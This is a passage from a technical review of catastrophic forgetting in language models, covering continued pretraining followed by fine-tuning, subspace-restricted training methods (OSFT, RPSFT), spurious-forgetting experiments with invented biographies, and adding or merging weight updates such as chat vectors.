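Ramasesh and colleagues also analyse a simplified network in which only the last layer learns during the second task. They prove that overlapping features are necessary for forgetting but not sufficient. If the second task used the same data as the first, for example, the features would overlap completely, but the network would just be trained further on the first task rather than forget it. They chose this simplification because the layers nearest the output caused most of the forgetting in their networks. Resetting those layers to their earlier values restored much of the lost accuracy.

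### Where language models break the assumptions

Perfect protection is hardly possible in a real language model. A layer with 2,048-dimensional inputs has at most 2,048 mutually perpendicular input directions, and the CPT text produces millions of different input vectors. These vectors probably use every direction to some extent, so none is completely free. A training method can at best avoid the directions that the old data uses heavily.

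If protection were exact, the first layer's outputs on old data wouldn't change, so the second layer would receive the same inputs as before, and so on up to the model's output. With approximate protection, each layer passes slightly altered inputs to the next, and the errors can build up. The φ's that Doan and colleagues hold fixed also change as a real model trains, and CPT on a new language may change them a lot.

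The derivation also assumed plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar optimiser, which rescales the step for each weight separately. Suppose the old input is (1, 2) and the new one is (2, −1). These inputs are perpendicular, so a plain gradient step on the new input doesn't change the old output. Adam's first step moves both weights by the same distance, in the direction (1, −1) or (−1, 1), which changes the old output by an amount equal to the learning rate.

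SFT also usually stops before the model fits every example exactly, and no model can predict raw text perfectly. The theorems are therefore more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for predicting how much a particular model will forget.

### Orthogonal Subspace Fine-Tuning

Training methods that restrict updates give a more direct test, because they change the directions and then measure what happens to the model's abilities. Freezing the lower layers is a blunt way to do this. Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues (2026), in *Sculpting Subspaces*, developed a finer one, Orthogonal Subspace Fine-Tuning (OSFT), which restricts directions within every layer. For each new task, it does three things:

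1. It applies the singular value decomposition to the weight matrices.
2. It freezes the parts with the largest singular values.
3. It trains the remaining parts, removing any component of their gradients that points along the frozen directions.

One version sets the share of directions it freezes in each layer by how closely the layer's outputs resemble its inputs. With the default settings, a typical layer keeps about 80% of its directions. Another version freezes nothing before the first task and a growing share before each later one. The optimiser rescales the gradients after the method restricts them, so the protection probably isn't exact.

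The method assumes that inputs from earlier tasks act mostly through the strong directions of the weights. Nayak and colleagues checked this in one matrix of Granite 8B, an IBM model. They passed inputs from an earlier task through each direction separately, leaving out the singular values. The three strongest directions gave outputs of size 55.5, 18.1 and 1.8, and the size kept falling after that. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one matrix in one layer.

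They compared OSFT with ordinary fine-tuning and other methods by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes coding, mathematics and work in several languages. One of the other methods, O-LoRA, trains small add-on matrices and penalises overlap with those from earlier tasks. Backward transfer is the change in a task's score from the end of its own training to the end of the sequence, averaged over tasks. The first column of results follows from the other two.

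| Method | Average accuracy just after each task | Average accuracy at the end | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequential fine-tuning | 30.3% | 23.0% | −8.3 |
| O-LoRA | 46.7% | 41.3% | −6.2 |
| OSFT | 54.6% | 48.4% | −7.1 |

OSFT ended about 25 points above ordinary sequential fine-tuning, but reduced forgetting accounts for only about one of those points. Nearly all the rest came from learning each task better initially. Separate models, each trained on one task, averaged 57.6%, so sequential fine-tuning was already doing badly on new tasks before it could forget them. Sequential fine-tuning may have damaged general abilities that the later tasks needed, or the training settings may not have suited it.

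The differences in final accuracy were even larger on 15 shorter language tasks with an older model, T5-Large. Ordinary fine-tuning finished at 7.4%, replaying old examples at 54.2%, O-LoRA at 69.6% and OSFT at 71.3%. Training on all the tasks together reached 76.5%.

The best evidence that directions matter comes from a test by Nayak and colleagues, who removed the restriction on gradients but kept the same parts frozen. This allowed the trainable parts to drift into the protected directions, and average accuracy on a sequence of classification tasks fell from 79.6% to 31.2%. From the same 79.6% baseline, halving the settings that control the frozen share lowered accuracy to 51.5%, and freezing far more than the default lowered it to 48.0%, presumably because the model had too little room to learn.

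Even so, protecting the strong directions didn't protect every ability. After the eight TRACE tasks, the OSFT model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, dropped from 26.1% to 7.7%. Its score on MMLU, which tests factual knowledge, rose slightly from 46.6% to 47.7%. The paper describes the loss of reasoning as a known problem when training data lacks worked reasoning steps. If these results come from the version that freezes nothing during the first task, some of the damage may also have happened then.

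A later stage of training can build on an earlier ability even when its updates stay largely out of the strongest directions in the weights. With updates restricted in this way, accuracy on one set of numerical problems in TRACE rose after the model trained on a related set.

### Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning

Jin and colleagues use a penalty instead of a strict barrier. Their method, RPSFT, adds this term to the SFT loss for each weight matrix:

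λ‖U_kᵀ(W − W₀)V_k‖²

W₀ is the matrix before SFT, and U_k and V_k contain its k strongest output and input directions. The value of k is 768 and the strength λ is 1. The method becomes ordinary SFT when k is zero, and it discourages any change to the matrix when k is at its maximum.

The penalty covers less than OSFT's barrier does. In the table, "strong" directions are the ones each method protects, and "weak" directions are the rest.

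| Part of the weight change | OSFT | RPSFT |
|---|---|---|
| Strong inputs to strong outputs | Blocks it | Penalises it |
| Strong inputs to weak outputs | Blocks it | Leaves it free |
| Weak inputs to strong outputs | Blocks it | Leaves it free |
| Weak inputs to weak outputs | Trains it | Leaves it free |

RPSFT therefore still allows the kind of interference in the example with words A and B, where an update responds to old inputs but changes different outputs. The parts it leaves free can also tilt the strong directions towards the weak ones. Even so, Jin and colleagues measured less rotation of the strong directions and smaller shifts in the models' internal states than under ordinary SFT.

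They fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on mathematics, then tested them on six mathematics benchmarks and six others covering science, general knowledge, instruction following, safety and truthfulness. The scores below are averages.

| Model | Maths: before SFT | Maths: ordinary SFT | Maths: RPSFT | Other: before SFT | Other: ordinary SFT | Other: RPSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.64 | 25.70 | 26.01 | 41.57 | 43.31 | 43.40 |
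| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.53 | 37.81 | 39.20 | 54.08 | 52.66 | 53.41 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.65 | 25.65 | 26.86 | 47.32 | 41.12 | 42.76 |

RPSFT avoided about half of the loss on other abilities in the larger Qwen model and about a quarter in the smaller one, and took 6% more computing time. Dynamic Fine-Tuning, a rival method that gives less weight to tokens the model rates as unlikely, lost less than RPSFT on the other benchmarks in both Qwen models. But it did worse than RPSFT at maths, scoring below the original models.

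In the smaller Qwen model, most of the loss remained, possibly because the penalty misses most of the sensitive directions. Jin and colleagues measured where the gradients were concentrated in the first attention layer. The part of the matrix linking the strongest directions made up about 5% of the space and contained about 20% of the total squared gradient. This is four times its proportional share, but about 80% of the squared gradient was elsewhere.

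Some of the loss was also recoverable. RL on mathematics alone, applied after ordinary SFT, raised the smaller Qwen model's average on the other benchmarks from 41.12 to 44.04.

Training Llama on maths also improved its other abilities, so ordinary SFT doesn't always need measures to protect them. Jin and colleagues found that Llama's update mostly aligned with the gradients for both maths and the other tasks. In the Qwen models, the alignment on other tasks was weaker and changed sign between layers. This fits the linear account, in which an overlapping update helps when the targets agree and harms when they don't, but three models are too few to confirm that account.

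### Protecting the CPT update specifically

OSFT and RPSFT both show that restricting the directions in which fine-tuning changes the weights can reduce the damage from ordinary fine-tuning. But neither method was tested on CPT in a new language followed by SFT. Neither identifies the directions that CPT changed, because both choose which directions to protect from the complete weight matrix, which mostly reflects the original pretraining. The change from CPT may be small compared with those weights and lie largely in the weaker directions, which both methods let SFT change freely.

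Two older methods that Doan and colleagues analyse could be used to protect CPT more precisely. Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD) stores information about how the model's outputs on old examples depend on its weights, then blocks any step that would change those outputs, even if the change would be an improvement. Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) stores old examples and restricts a step only if it would raise the loss on them, so new updates can still build on earlier learning.

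Developers could fine-tune the same CPT model once with OGD, once with GEM, and once without restrictions, using CPT text as the stored examples, and then compare the loss on other CPT text. Overlap helped if the loss is lower with GEM than with OGD, and it also did harm if the loss is higher with unrestricted SFT than with GEM.

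## A controlled experiment with invented biographies

Zheng and colleagues interpret their experiment as showing that one overlapping update built on what a small model had learned and a later one damaged it. They trained the model from scratch on facts about invented people, taught it to answer questions about those people, and then trained it on questions about new ones. Because they generated all the data, they knew which facts the model could have learned at each stage.

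### Separating facts from the ability to use them

Each invented person has a unique name and six attributes: birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and the city where they work. The attributes come at random from fixed lists, such as 200 American cities and 100 majors, so knowing about one person doesn't help with another. Training had three stages:

| Stage | Training text | New facts? | Steps | Initial learning rate |
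|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Statements about 100,000 people | Yes | 80,000 | 0.001 |
| Task 0 | Questions and answers about 50,000 of those people | No | 62,500 | 0.000005 |
| Task 1 | Questions and answers about 20,000 new people | Yes | 62,500 | 0.000005 |

Pretraining stands in for CPT here, since it teaches facts through raw text, and Task 0 stands in for SFT. The model has already read the facts it needs before Task 0 starts, so it only has to learn to use them to answer questions. Questions about the 50,000 people left out of Task 0 can test whether it has learned this, because a model that had merely memorised the Task 0 answers would fail them.

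Zheng and colleagues call this ability to apply stored knowledge to a task "task alignment". A model can fail a question because it has lost the fact or because it has lost task alignment, and researchers can use this design to find out which.

### The fall in accuracy

During the first 150 steps of Task 1, accuracy on Task 0, measured as the average probability the model gave to the first token of the right answer, fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. At 48 questions per step, the model had by then seen at most 7,200 of the 120,000 new questions. Accuracy later rose slowly to about 20%. On the stricter test of producing the whole answer, the model's final accuracy was 11%.

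Zheng and colleagues mapped the loss along the direction in which those 150 steps moved the weights and the direction of the remaining steps. Moving along the first direction sharply lowered the loss on Task 1 and raised it on Task 0. They conclude that the early steps undid the Task 0 alignment.

Lowering the learning rate delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, which suggests the fall wasn't just instability at the start of training. With plain gradient descent, halving the rate delayed the fall from about 3,000 steps to about 6,000. With AdamW, a variant of Adam, a tenfold cut delayed it from about 200 steps to about 1,000. The amount of new material mattered more, since the fall was slight when each new task covered only a few people.

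It's unclear what the model lost. It can't simply have forgotten how to answer questions of the form used in Task 0, because the Task 1 questions had exactly the same form. The important difference was that the model had no facts about the new people. It may have begun Task 1 by giving confident wrong answers, and the quickest way to lower the loss would then be to rely less on whatever information a name retrieved. This would also harm its answers about the old people. This explanation would account for a large fall before the model had time to memorise many new facts, but the experiment doesn't test it.

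### Recovery tests

To test whether the model still stored the old facts, Zheng and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout training, trained each one for a single pass on half of the Task 0 questions, and tested it on the other half. The halves covered different facts, so the retraining could restore the model's ability to answer the test questions without teaching it the answers. A model guessing at random would name the right birth city once in 200 attempts.

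Checkpoints from the first 150 steps of Task 1 recovered to nearly 100%, and the final checkpoint to 96%. Recovery was scored on the whole answer, while the earlier fall was measured on the first token only, so the difference in scoring can't have inflated the recovery. Almost all the facts had survived 62,500 steps of training on data about other people. Zheng and colleagues use the term "spurious forgetting" for a loss of performance that such retraining can reverse.

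The retraining was brief compared with the original stages, but half of the Task 0 questions would still take at least 3,000 steps at the usual batch size, about twenty times as many as had caused the damage. The 96% is evidence that the facts survived two stages of SFT. It doesn't show that anything from the first round of Task 0 survived, because the retraining taught Task 0 again. A model fresh from pretraining should pass the same test if given the same training.

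Counting the steps needed for recovery would help answer that second question. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, measured relearning speed in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model learned invented facts, trained on about 3,000 others, and then relearned the originals. For comparison, Zhou exposed it to the same names and answers without connecting them. In all three runs, the model relearned the original facts faster than it learned these controls, and it needed about 18% fewer updates than for facts it had never seen. Learning a wrong answer to the same question first gave no detectable advantage, so practice with the question doesn't explain the difference. The model had kept more than its answers showed, but it still needed most of the relearning and had only partly forgotten the facts.

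A recovery test is easiest to interpret when the retraining data can't contain the answers. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) applies a similar standard to models deliberately trained to forget something, counting the forgetting as reversible if brief relearning almost restores the original score. In *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yang and colleagues restored performance on old tasks without retraining, either by giving the model part of a correct line of reasoning or by adding a meaningless suffix to the instructions. The suffix is better evidence because it contains no information about the answer.

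### What the angles showed

Zheng and colleagues applied their average-angle measure to the weight changes from different stages for eight kinds of matrix, including the attention and MLP matrices and the embeddings. A small angle means that two changes used nearly the same space.

| Changes compared | Spaces used | What happened to the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and Task 0 | Nearly the same, except in the input embeddings | The model learned to answer questions using facts from pretraining |
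| Task 0 and the first 150 steps of Task 1 | Close | Accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10% |
| The first 150 steps of Task 1 and the rest of Task 1 | Clearly different, most of all in the lower layers | The model learned the new facts, and accuracy on Task 0 stayed low |

Task 0 built on pretraining, whereas the start of Task 1 badly damaged performance on Task 0, yet each moved the weights in nearly the same space as the stage before. The angles alone therefore can't show whether a stage built on the previous one. If CPT and SFT on Tibetan shared a subspace, that would fit consolidation and reversal equally well, and a signed measure or a test of behaviour would be needed to tell them apart.

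The first row is weaker evidence than it appears because pretraining started from random weights and ran for 80,000 steps. Its changes probably used most of the 768 available directions, so small angles would be likely even by chance. The input embeddings might be an exception because Task 0 changed them in a new way, or only because pretraining had used fewer directions there. The contrast between upper and lower layers in the last row is more informative, provided the updates used similar numbers of directions in both sets of layers.

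The word "undo" also needs care. The evidence for it comes from the loss, and Zheng and colleagues don't report the signed cosine between the Task 0 update and the first 150 steps of Task 1. Another of their measurements limits how direct the reversal can have been. They ran those steps ten times and found that the resulting updates had an average cosine of only 0.4 with one another. Ten directions that scattered can't all point straight back along the Task 0 update. If 0.4 is the average over all pairs, the average of the ten updates, each scaled to length 1, has a length of

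√((10 + 90 × 0.4) / 100) ≈ 0.68

and no fixed direction can have a higher average cosine with them than that. The model evidently had many ways to lose the Task 0 alignment, and most of them involved a good deal of sideways movement.

Those steps also probably moved the weights only a little. Task 0 had run for 62,500 steps at about the same learning rate, so 150 steps are unlikely to have cancelled much of its update. In the toy model's terms, *a* may have been only slightly negative while accuracy fell by about 90 points.

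During Task 1, Zheng and colleagues tracked the model's hidden states (the lists of numbers passed between layers) for people from pretraining. Along their main direction of variation, the states shifted noticeably between steps 100 and 150 and again between step 200 and the end. These shifts cancelled, leaving almost no net change over the whole of Task 1. Comparing only the start and end would have missed them and made the states look stable, even though the model had lost most of its accuracy on Task 0.

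### Freezing the lower layers

Because the lower layers diverged most, Zheng and colleagues tried keeping them and the input embeddings fixed during Task 1, and compared this with other ways to prevent forgetting. Of these methods, only replay uses stored questions from Task 0. The table gives the best version of each method that still reached 99% on Task 1.

| Method during Task 1 | Task 0 accuracy | Task 1 accuracy |
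|---|---|---|
| No protection | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Gradient projection (blocks the average direction of the first 150 steps) | 13.3% | 99.9% |
| EWC (penalises changes to important weights) | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| LAMOL (the model generates old examples to practise on) | 18.9% | 99.9% |
| Task vector (subtracts part of the early weight change afterwards) | 22.6% | 99.4% |
| Freezing the bottom eight layers | 39.7% | 99.9% |
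| Freezing the bottom seven layers and stopping early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replaying 20% of the old questions | 76.9% | 99.9% |
| Replaying 50% of the old questions | 80.6% | 99.9% |

Freezing worked much better than the other methods that used no old data. Most of the gain came from freezing, and stopping training as soon as Task 1 accuracy passed 99% added a few points. Gradient projection probably failed because the harmful direction varied so much between runs that blocking the average direction left many other harmful directions open.

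With the lower layers frozen, the model still left more than half of the Task 0 questions unanswered, although the recovery test suggests that it retained nearly all the answers. Changes to the lower layers therefore can't be the only reason old facts become inaccessible. Replay worked far better, but half of each batch consisted of old questions, so the model was still being trained on Task 0.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, offer another explanation for why freezing helps. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions, half of which it could already answer, then tested it on other facts that it could answer questions about correctly before this training.

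| Weights trained | New facts learned | Other known facts still answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| MLP layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

In their experiment, freezing protected old facts by stopping the model from learning new ones. That can't fully explain the biography result, because the frozen model there learned almost all of Task 1. Unlike in the biography experiment, Kaplan and colleagues saw accuracy on old facts decline gradually as the model learned new ones, with no collapse at the start. Half of their training questions had answers the model already knew, while Task 1 had no such questions. Those questions probably worked like replay and kept the model recalling facts it had already learned.

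They also found that facts about invented places with realistic names caused more damage as the number of facts grew, while a million facts attached to random codes caused almost none. The biography experiment used the realistic kind of name, since the names of its old and new people came from the same lists.

Freezing had mixed results in released models. When Llama 3 8B learned eight tasks in sequence, freezing its bottom three layers raised the final average from 47.4% to 53.2%. When the same model learned ten batches of factual corrections, freezing three layers lowered the score from 62.5% to 53.8%, while freezing one layer after the first batch raised it to 70.9%. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the model needing more flexibility when new data contains unfamiliar facts and formats. They also report that an apparent loss of safety training in a released chat model was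 largely reversible. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) later tested freezing among other methods and concluded that general protection against forgetting doesn't preserve a model's ability to follow translation-specific instructions.

### The proof and its assumptions

Zheng and colleagues support their account with a theorem about a simplified network. It has L linear layers, each of which adds its result to its input, as transformer layers do, but it has no attention and no nonlinear steps. The proof assumes that every weight matrix W is small and that every update ΔW satisfies

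WᵀΔW = 0

This means that the update writes only to output directions that W doesn't use. Under these assumptions, training moves the hidden states nearly perpendicular to their main direction, which the paper takes as a sign that the knowledge may survive. The change in the final output is at most

L·ε·(1 + δ)^(L−1)·‖X₀‖

where ε limits the size of each update, δ limits the size of each weight matrix and X₀ is the input. Freezing layers reduces the number that contribute, so it lowers this limit.

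If W is a square matrix of full rank, it uses every output direction, so only a zero update satisfies the condition on ΔW exactly. At best, real updates avoid the directions that W uses most. The condition also doesn't seem to describe the steps that did the most damage. According to the angles reported in the paper, the first 150 steps of Task 1 stayed close to the space of Task 0, which in most matrices was nearly the space of pretraining, and the nearly perpendicular movement came later.

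The formula also gives no reason to freeze the lower layers in particular, since freezing any layer lowers the limit by the same amount. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and choose the lower layers because only those showed nearly perpendicular updates. The theorem is therefore compatible with the freezing result, but most of the support for freezing the lower layers comes from the measurements.

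### A collapse that reverses itself

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), the most detailed follow-up, gives a different account of how training can hide facts. Palit, Draye and colleagues pretrained a small transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B. They split each list of possible answers, such as cities or universities, in half, so that the two groups shared no answers. They then trained the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half.

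Recall of the facts about A fell to 12%, partly recovered as the model learned about the new people, and then slowly declined. Nothing about A appeared in the training data during this time, so the recovery must have come from facts the model still stored. At the lowest point, 86% of A's correct answers still ranked first among the answers in A's half, but the model now ranked answers from the other half above most of them.

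Palit and colleagues trace this to a shift that all the facts share. Early in training, every new example pushes the model towards B's half of the answers, and because the questions are similar, this also affects questions about A. When the researchers subtracted the average change in the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. The shift shrinks again once the model has learned the new facts individually, because the model rescales its hidden states to a fixed size, so a large shared component weakens the details that distinguish one person from another. The slow decline comes from changes specific to each fact, which training doesn't reverse.

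This mechanism probably doesn't fully explain the original biography result. Zheng and colleagues drew the answers for old and new people from the same lists. When Palit and colleagues gave their new people answers from both halves, the model forgot slowly and steadily instead of collapsing. Something else must have made the facts inaccessible in Task 1, though it could still have been a shift shared by all the questions.

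The studies also disagree about where the damage occurs. Zheng and colleagues emphasise the lower layers and the input embeddings. Palit and colleagues restored one group of weights at a time at the lowest point of the collapse, and found that the input embeddings accounted for only 2% of the shared shift, while the attention matrices that write into the hidden states accounted for 84%. In a version of the model with MLP layers, those layers and the same attention matrices each accounted for about half. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also concludes that learning about new people mostly alters MLP layers, while *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) locates the problem in the output layer. The models and data differ too much for any of these results to rule out the others, but the results make it risky to assume that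 protecting the embeddings will be enough.

Palit and colleagues found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights. Training on invented people lowered its recall of 422 real facts from 87% to 28% in 80 steps. When they removed the strongest singular direction from the update to each weight matrix in the layers, recall rose to 77%. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The harmful part made up only about 15% of a typical update's squared length, so a cosine or overlap computed for the whole update would mostly reflect the other 85%.

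After 400 steps, the edit raised recall of the old facts from 38% to 70% but lowered recall of the new ones from 90% to 40%. Recovery without an edit depended on the data. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall of the old facts kept falling even after the model had learned every new one. Palit and colleagues suggest that the shared shift stayed useful in this case because a product's type helps predict its manufacturer, so training did not reverse it.

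### How far the result applies to CPT

The learning rates in the biography experiment favoured the survival of pretrained knowledge. Pretraining began with a rate 200 times that of the later stages, so learning the facts probably changed the weights much more than Task 1 could. Most CPT and SFT runs have a smaller gap, such as the fivefold one in the Tibetan study.

The model was also small and had no training before it was pretrained on the biographies. A real CPT run updates weights that already store a great deal of knowledge from the original pretraining. Some of the new material will also resemble that knowledge, an overlap that Zheng and colleagues deliberately excluded so that they could tell old knowledge from new.

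Invented biographies consist of separate facts, each with one right answer. Knowing a language also involves grammar and spelling that apply across millions of sentences. SFT on Tibetan would continue to train those skills, but SFT in another language would not. None of these experiments tested whether those skills are retained as well as facts such as birthdays.

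## Adding and removing updates by hand

Researchers can also edit weights directly, without further training. They can add an update to a model whose training didn't include it, or remove part of an update, and then test the result. If an instruction update computed without CPT works when added to a CPT model, instruction following doesn't depend on reusing CPT's directions. If a model performs just as well after losing part of its CPT update, SFT could reverse that part without hurting performance.

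### Chat vectors

The method of adding an instruction update after CPT comes from Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*. They wanted to give non-English models the chat abilities of Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had made by tuning its Llama 2 base model. They subtracted the base weights from the chat weights and added the difference to a Llama 2 model that had been through CPT in another language:

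final weights = W₁ + τ, where τ = W_chat − W₀

Here τ is the chat vector. Meta trained the chat model from the original base, so nothing in τ reflects the CPT.

The main experiment began with CPT on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. It then compared adding the chat vector with running SFT on about 80,000 Chinese prompts and responses, most of them generated by GPT-4. Another experiment made the same comparison with Chinese-LLaMA, a public model that already had a fine-tuned version. GPT-4 graded the answers to 80 questions on a scale where its own answers counted as 10.

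| Steps after the base model | Traditional Chinese model | Chinese-LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| CPT, then add the chat vector | 7.03 | 7.07 |
| CPT, then SFT | 6.13 | 7.58 |
| CPT, then SFT, then add the chat vector | 7.37 | 7.86 |

The chat vector performed better than SFT in one model and worse in the other. It gave both models usable instruction following in Chinese even though it was derived independently of the Chinese CPT, so this ability doesn't have to build on the CPT update.

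The comparison with SFT is uneven, though, because Meta's chat training included both SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it probably used much better data than the 80,000 generated pairs. Using both SFT and the chat vector gave the highest score in each column, which suggests they contributed different things, but a gain of 0.3 points on 80 questions could be noise.

The chat vector also interfered with what the model had learned in CPT. With it added, Chinese-LLaMA answered 65.0% of the 80 questions in Chinese, and 20.9% of a set of safety prompts. The SFT version answered in Chinese every time. Halving the chat vector brought back the Chinese answers but lowered the model's score from 7.07 to 4.61. Subtracting the chat vector would have restored the CPT model exactly, so a second update can suppress a behaviour without erasing the first update.

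Huang and colleagues also checked for forgetting in a smaller, 7-billion-weight model. After CPT and Chinese SFT, it scored 1.64 on the English version of the questions, compared with 7.04 with the chat vector and 7.91 for Llama 2-Chat. The SFT model's score may be low partly because it answered in Chinese, since the grading covered the choice of language. Huang and colleagues also conclude that the chat vector largely preserved the model's knowledge, but the evidence for this is poor. On a Chinese multiple-choice exam, the CPT model scored 25.9%, the SFT version 27.3% and the chat-vector version 26.9%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the CPT model had little measurable knowledge to lose.

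#### The same method in Llama 3

In Jindal and colleagues' experiment with recent news, the Llama 3 8B base model averaged 51.41 over their tests after CPT on a billion tokens. Adding the instruction update raised the average to 63.12, slightly above the 62.94 of Meta's original instruction-tuned model. Running CPT on the instruction-tuned model instead gave 58.00. Because the tests covered only general abilities, they show that the instruction update worked after CPT but not whether the model retained its new knowledge of the news once the update was added.

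One result suggests the fit was imperfect. On the GSM8K maths problems, the combined model scored 73.16% under lenient scoring but 49.51% when the answer had to be in a set format. Meta's instruction-tuned model scored about 75% both ways. The combined model could still do most of the maths but had become less reliable at putting the answer in the required format.

Cao and colleagues added the Llama 3 post-training update to the newer Llama 3.1 base model. In the 70-billion-weight version, this raised the GSM8K score from 1.3% to 92.3% and the score on a test of software tool use from 13.3% to 82.9%. They highlight that the combined model reached about 95% of the average score of Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3.1. By the same calculation, the older instruction-tuned Llama 3 also reaches about 95%. The abilities gained in post-training therefore transferred almost intact, but the newer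 base did not raise the average at this size.

### Low cosines in Gemma 3

In *OPTIMER*, Song and Utiyama (2026) measured the angle between CPT updates and an instruction update for Gemma 3 27B, which neither of those Llama 3 experiments did. They ran CPT separately on Japanese, Chinese, English, mathematics and code, with a billion tokens of each, and compared each CPT update with the difference between Google's instruction-tuned model and the base model.

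The cosine between the instruction update and a CPT update was about 0.03, so each accounts for about 0.1% of the other's squared length. A cosine of 0.03 is still around 5,000 times the typical value for two random directions in a model with 27 billion weights. The similarity was nearly uniform across layers, apart from slightly higher values in the very middle ones, so the low overall value didn't come from strong agreement in some layers cancelling strong opposition in others. Cancellation within a layer is still possible.

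Two CPT updates trained on different data were much more alike than the instruction and CPT updates were, with cosines of 0.29 to 0.31. With an update trained on unrelated data as the baseline, as earlier comparisons suggested, the instruction update had unusually little in common with CPT. The kind of training data may explain this, but the CPT runs also shared a learning rate, optimiser and batch size, while Google used its own training setup for the instruction model.

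Song and Utiyama left the embedding matrix and output head out of their merges to preserve the base model's representation of tokens, and they also mention freezing the embeddings during CPT. Their results therefore can't show whether instruction training and CPT agree in the embeddings, which were among the most changed parts of the Tibetan model and might be where learning a new script matters most.

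#### From separate updates to sequential SFT

In a Gemma comparison, both updates start from the same base model. In sequential training, SFT starts from the CPT model, where the gradients are different, so its update may take a different direction.

A low cosine between separately trained updates doesn't establish a low cosine between successive ones, because the SFT update can change with the starting checkpoint. In the four-skill experiment with Qwen, the same SFT data produced updates with a cosine of 0.77 when training started from two different checkpoints. If SFT on Gemma behaved similarly, the SFT update after CPT would have a cosine of 0.77 with the SFT update from the base. The SFT update from the base has a cosine of 0.03 with the CPT update, but the one after CPT could then have any cosine with the CPT update between about −0.61 and 0.66. Values near those limits are unlikely,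 because all of the difference between the two SFT updates would have to lie along the CPT direction.

### Scores after merging

Song and Utiyama's method, OptiMer, combines the updates as a weighted sum:

W = W₀ + α_IT·τ_IT + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …

Here τ_IT is the instruction update, the other τ's are CPT updates, and the α's are merge weights. The merging software also drops part of each update at random and scales up the rest. An automatic search tries 100 combinations of merge weights, scores each on a sample of benchmark questions and keeps the best.

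To see how much the instruction weight matters, they merged the instruction update with only the English CPT update. They describe the CPT update's weight as fixed at 1. HumanEval, in the table, is a programming test.

| Weight on instruction update | GSM8K | HumanEval | Average of nine scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.42 | 0.00 | 42.11 |
| 0.2 | 54.81 | 1.83 | 50.63 |
| 0.4 | 73.16 | 45.12 | 60.96 |
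| 0.6 | 80.82 | 66.46 | 66.36 |
| 0.8 | 80.82 | 28.05 | 61.31 |
| 0.9 | 80.36 | 8.54 | 58.39 |
| 1.0 | 14.86 | 1.83 | 39.17 |
| Instruction-tuned model without CPT | 15.39 | 2.44 | 39.44 |

The best instruction weight was 0.6, and Song and Utiyama attribute the decline above it to dilution of the CPT update. But the CPT update shouldn't be diluted if its weight is fixed at 1, and the last two rows are hard to reconcile with that stated setting. At an instruction weight of 1.0, all nine scores were within a point of the instruction-tuned model's, as though the merge contained no CPT update. The two weights may instead have added up to 1, so raising one lowered the other.

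The original models' scores are also too low to be a fair baseline. The base model got 31.59% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 0.83% on GSM8K. The instruction-tuned model often produced empty or repetitive code. Perhaps both original models handled the test format poorly, and CPT helped them handle it better. This would explain how even a small contribution from English text could raise GSM8K from about 15% to 80%, a gain too large to plausibly come from better mathematics. Most of the gain over the originals is therefore weak evidence that merging combined two sets of abilities.

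Comparing the merged models with each other avoids that problem. Each row below describes a model made by merging one CPT update with the instruction update at a weight of 0.6.

| CPT data | Japanese tasks | Chinese exam | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43.06 | 62.56 | 79.98 | 71.95 |
| Japanese | 72.50 | 62.48 | 83.78 | 68.29 |
| Chinese | 57.98 | 62.85 | 82.18 | 71.95 |
| Mathematics | 72.79 | 63.37 | 82.64 | 57.32 |
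| Code | 73.39 | 62.26 | 81.96 | 64.63 |

The matching CPT data did not give the best result in any of these four tests. Code data gave the best Japanese score, mathematics data the best Chinese score, and Japanese data the best GSM8K score. When Song and Utiyama searched for the best weights for Japanese, the Japanese update received a weight of only 0.055 and the mathematics update 0.489. The merged models worked well, but these benchmarks barely measure what each CPT run was meant to teach, so they can't show whether the merge preserved it.

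Low cosines didn't guarantee that the updates would combine safely either. An equal-weight merge of Japanese CPT, mathematics CPT and the instruction update scored 1.6% on MBPP, another programming test, while a merge with tuned merge weights scored 70.4%. The equal-weight models often produced code with faults such as missing indentation, so they had lost a formatting skill needed to pass the tests.

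A similar trade-off exists in models without an added CPT stage. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Instruct Models for Free* that scaling down the instruction update made models better at learning from examples in the prompt but somewhat worse at following instructions.

### Rewinding parts of a CPT update

Removing part of an update tests whether the model needs that part. Borodin and colleagues did this with CPT updates in OLMo 2 models of 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion weights. Their experiments covered CPT on mathematics, instruction data, code and ordinary text. The instruction data served as CPT text, so no run had a separate SFT stage after CPT.

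In the similar norm profiles described earlier, MLP changes grew towards the later layers, and ordinary text, which most resembled the original pretraining data, caused the smallest changes. CPT barely changed the singular values in any domain, which helps explain why the models did as well on GSM8K with the old values restored. Comparing singular values before and after training could therefore miss nearly all of what CPT taught. The values still matter, since shuffling all of them within a matrix reduced performance almost to zero.

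#### Attention heads

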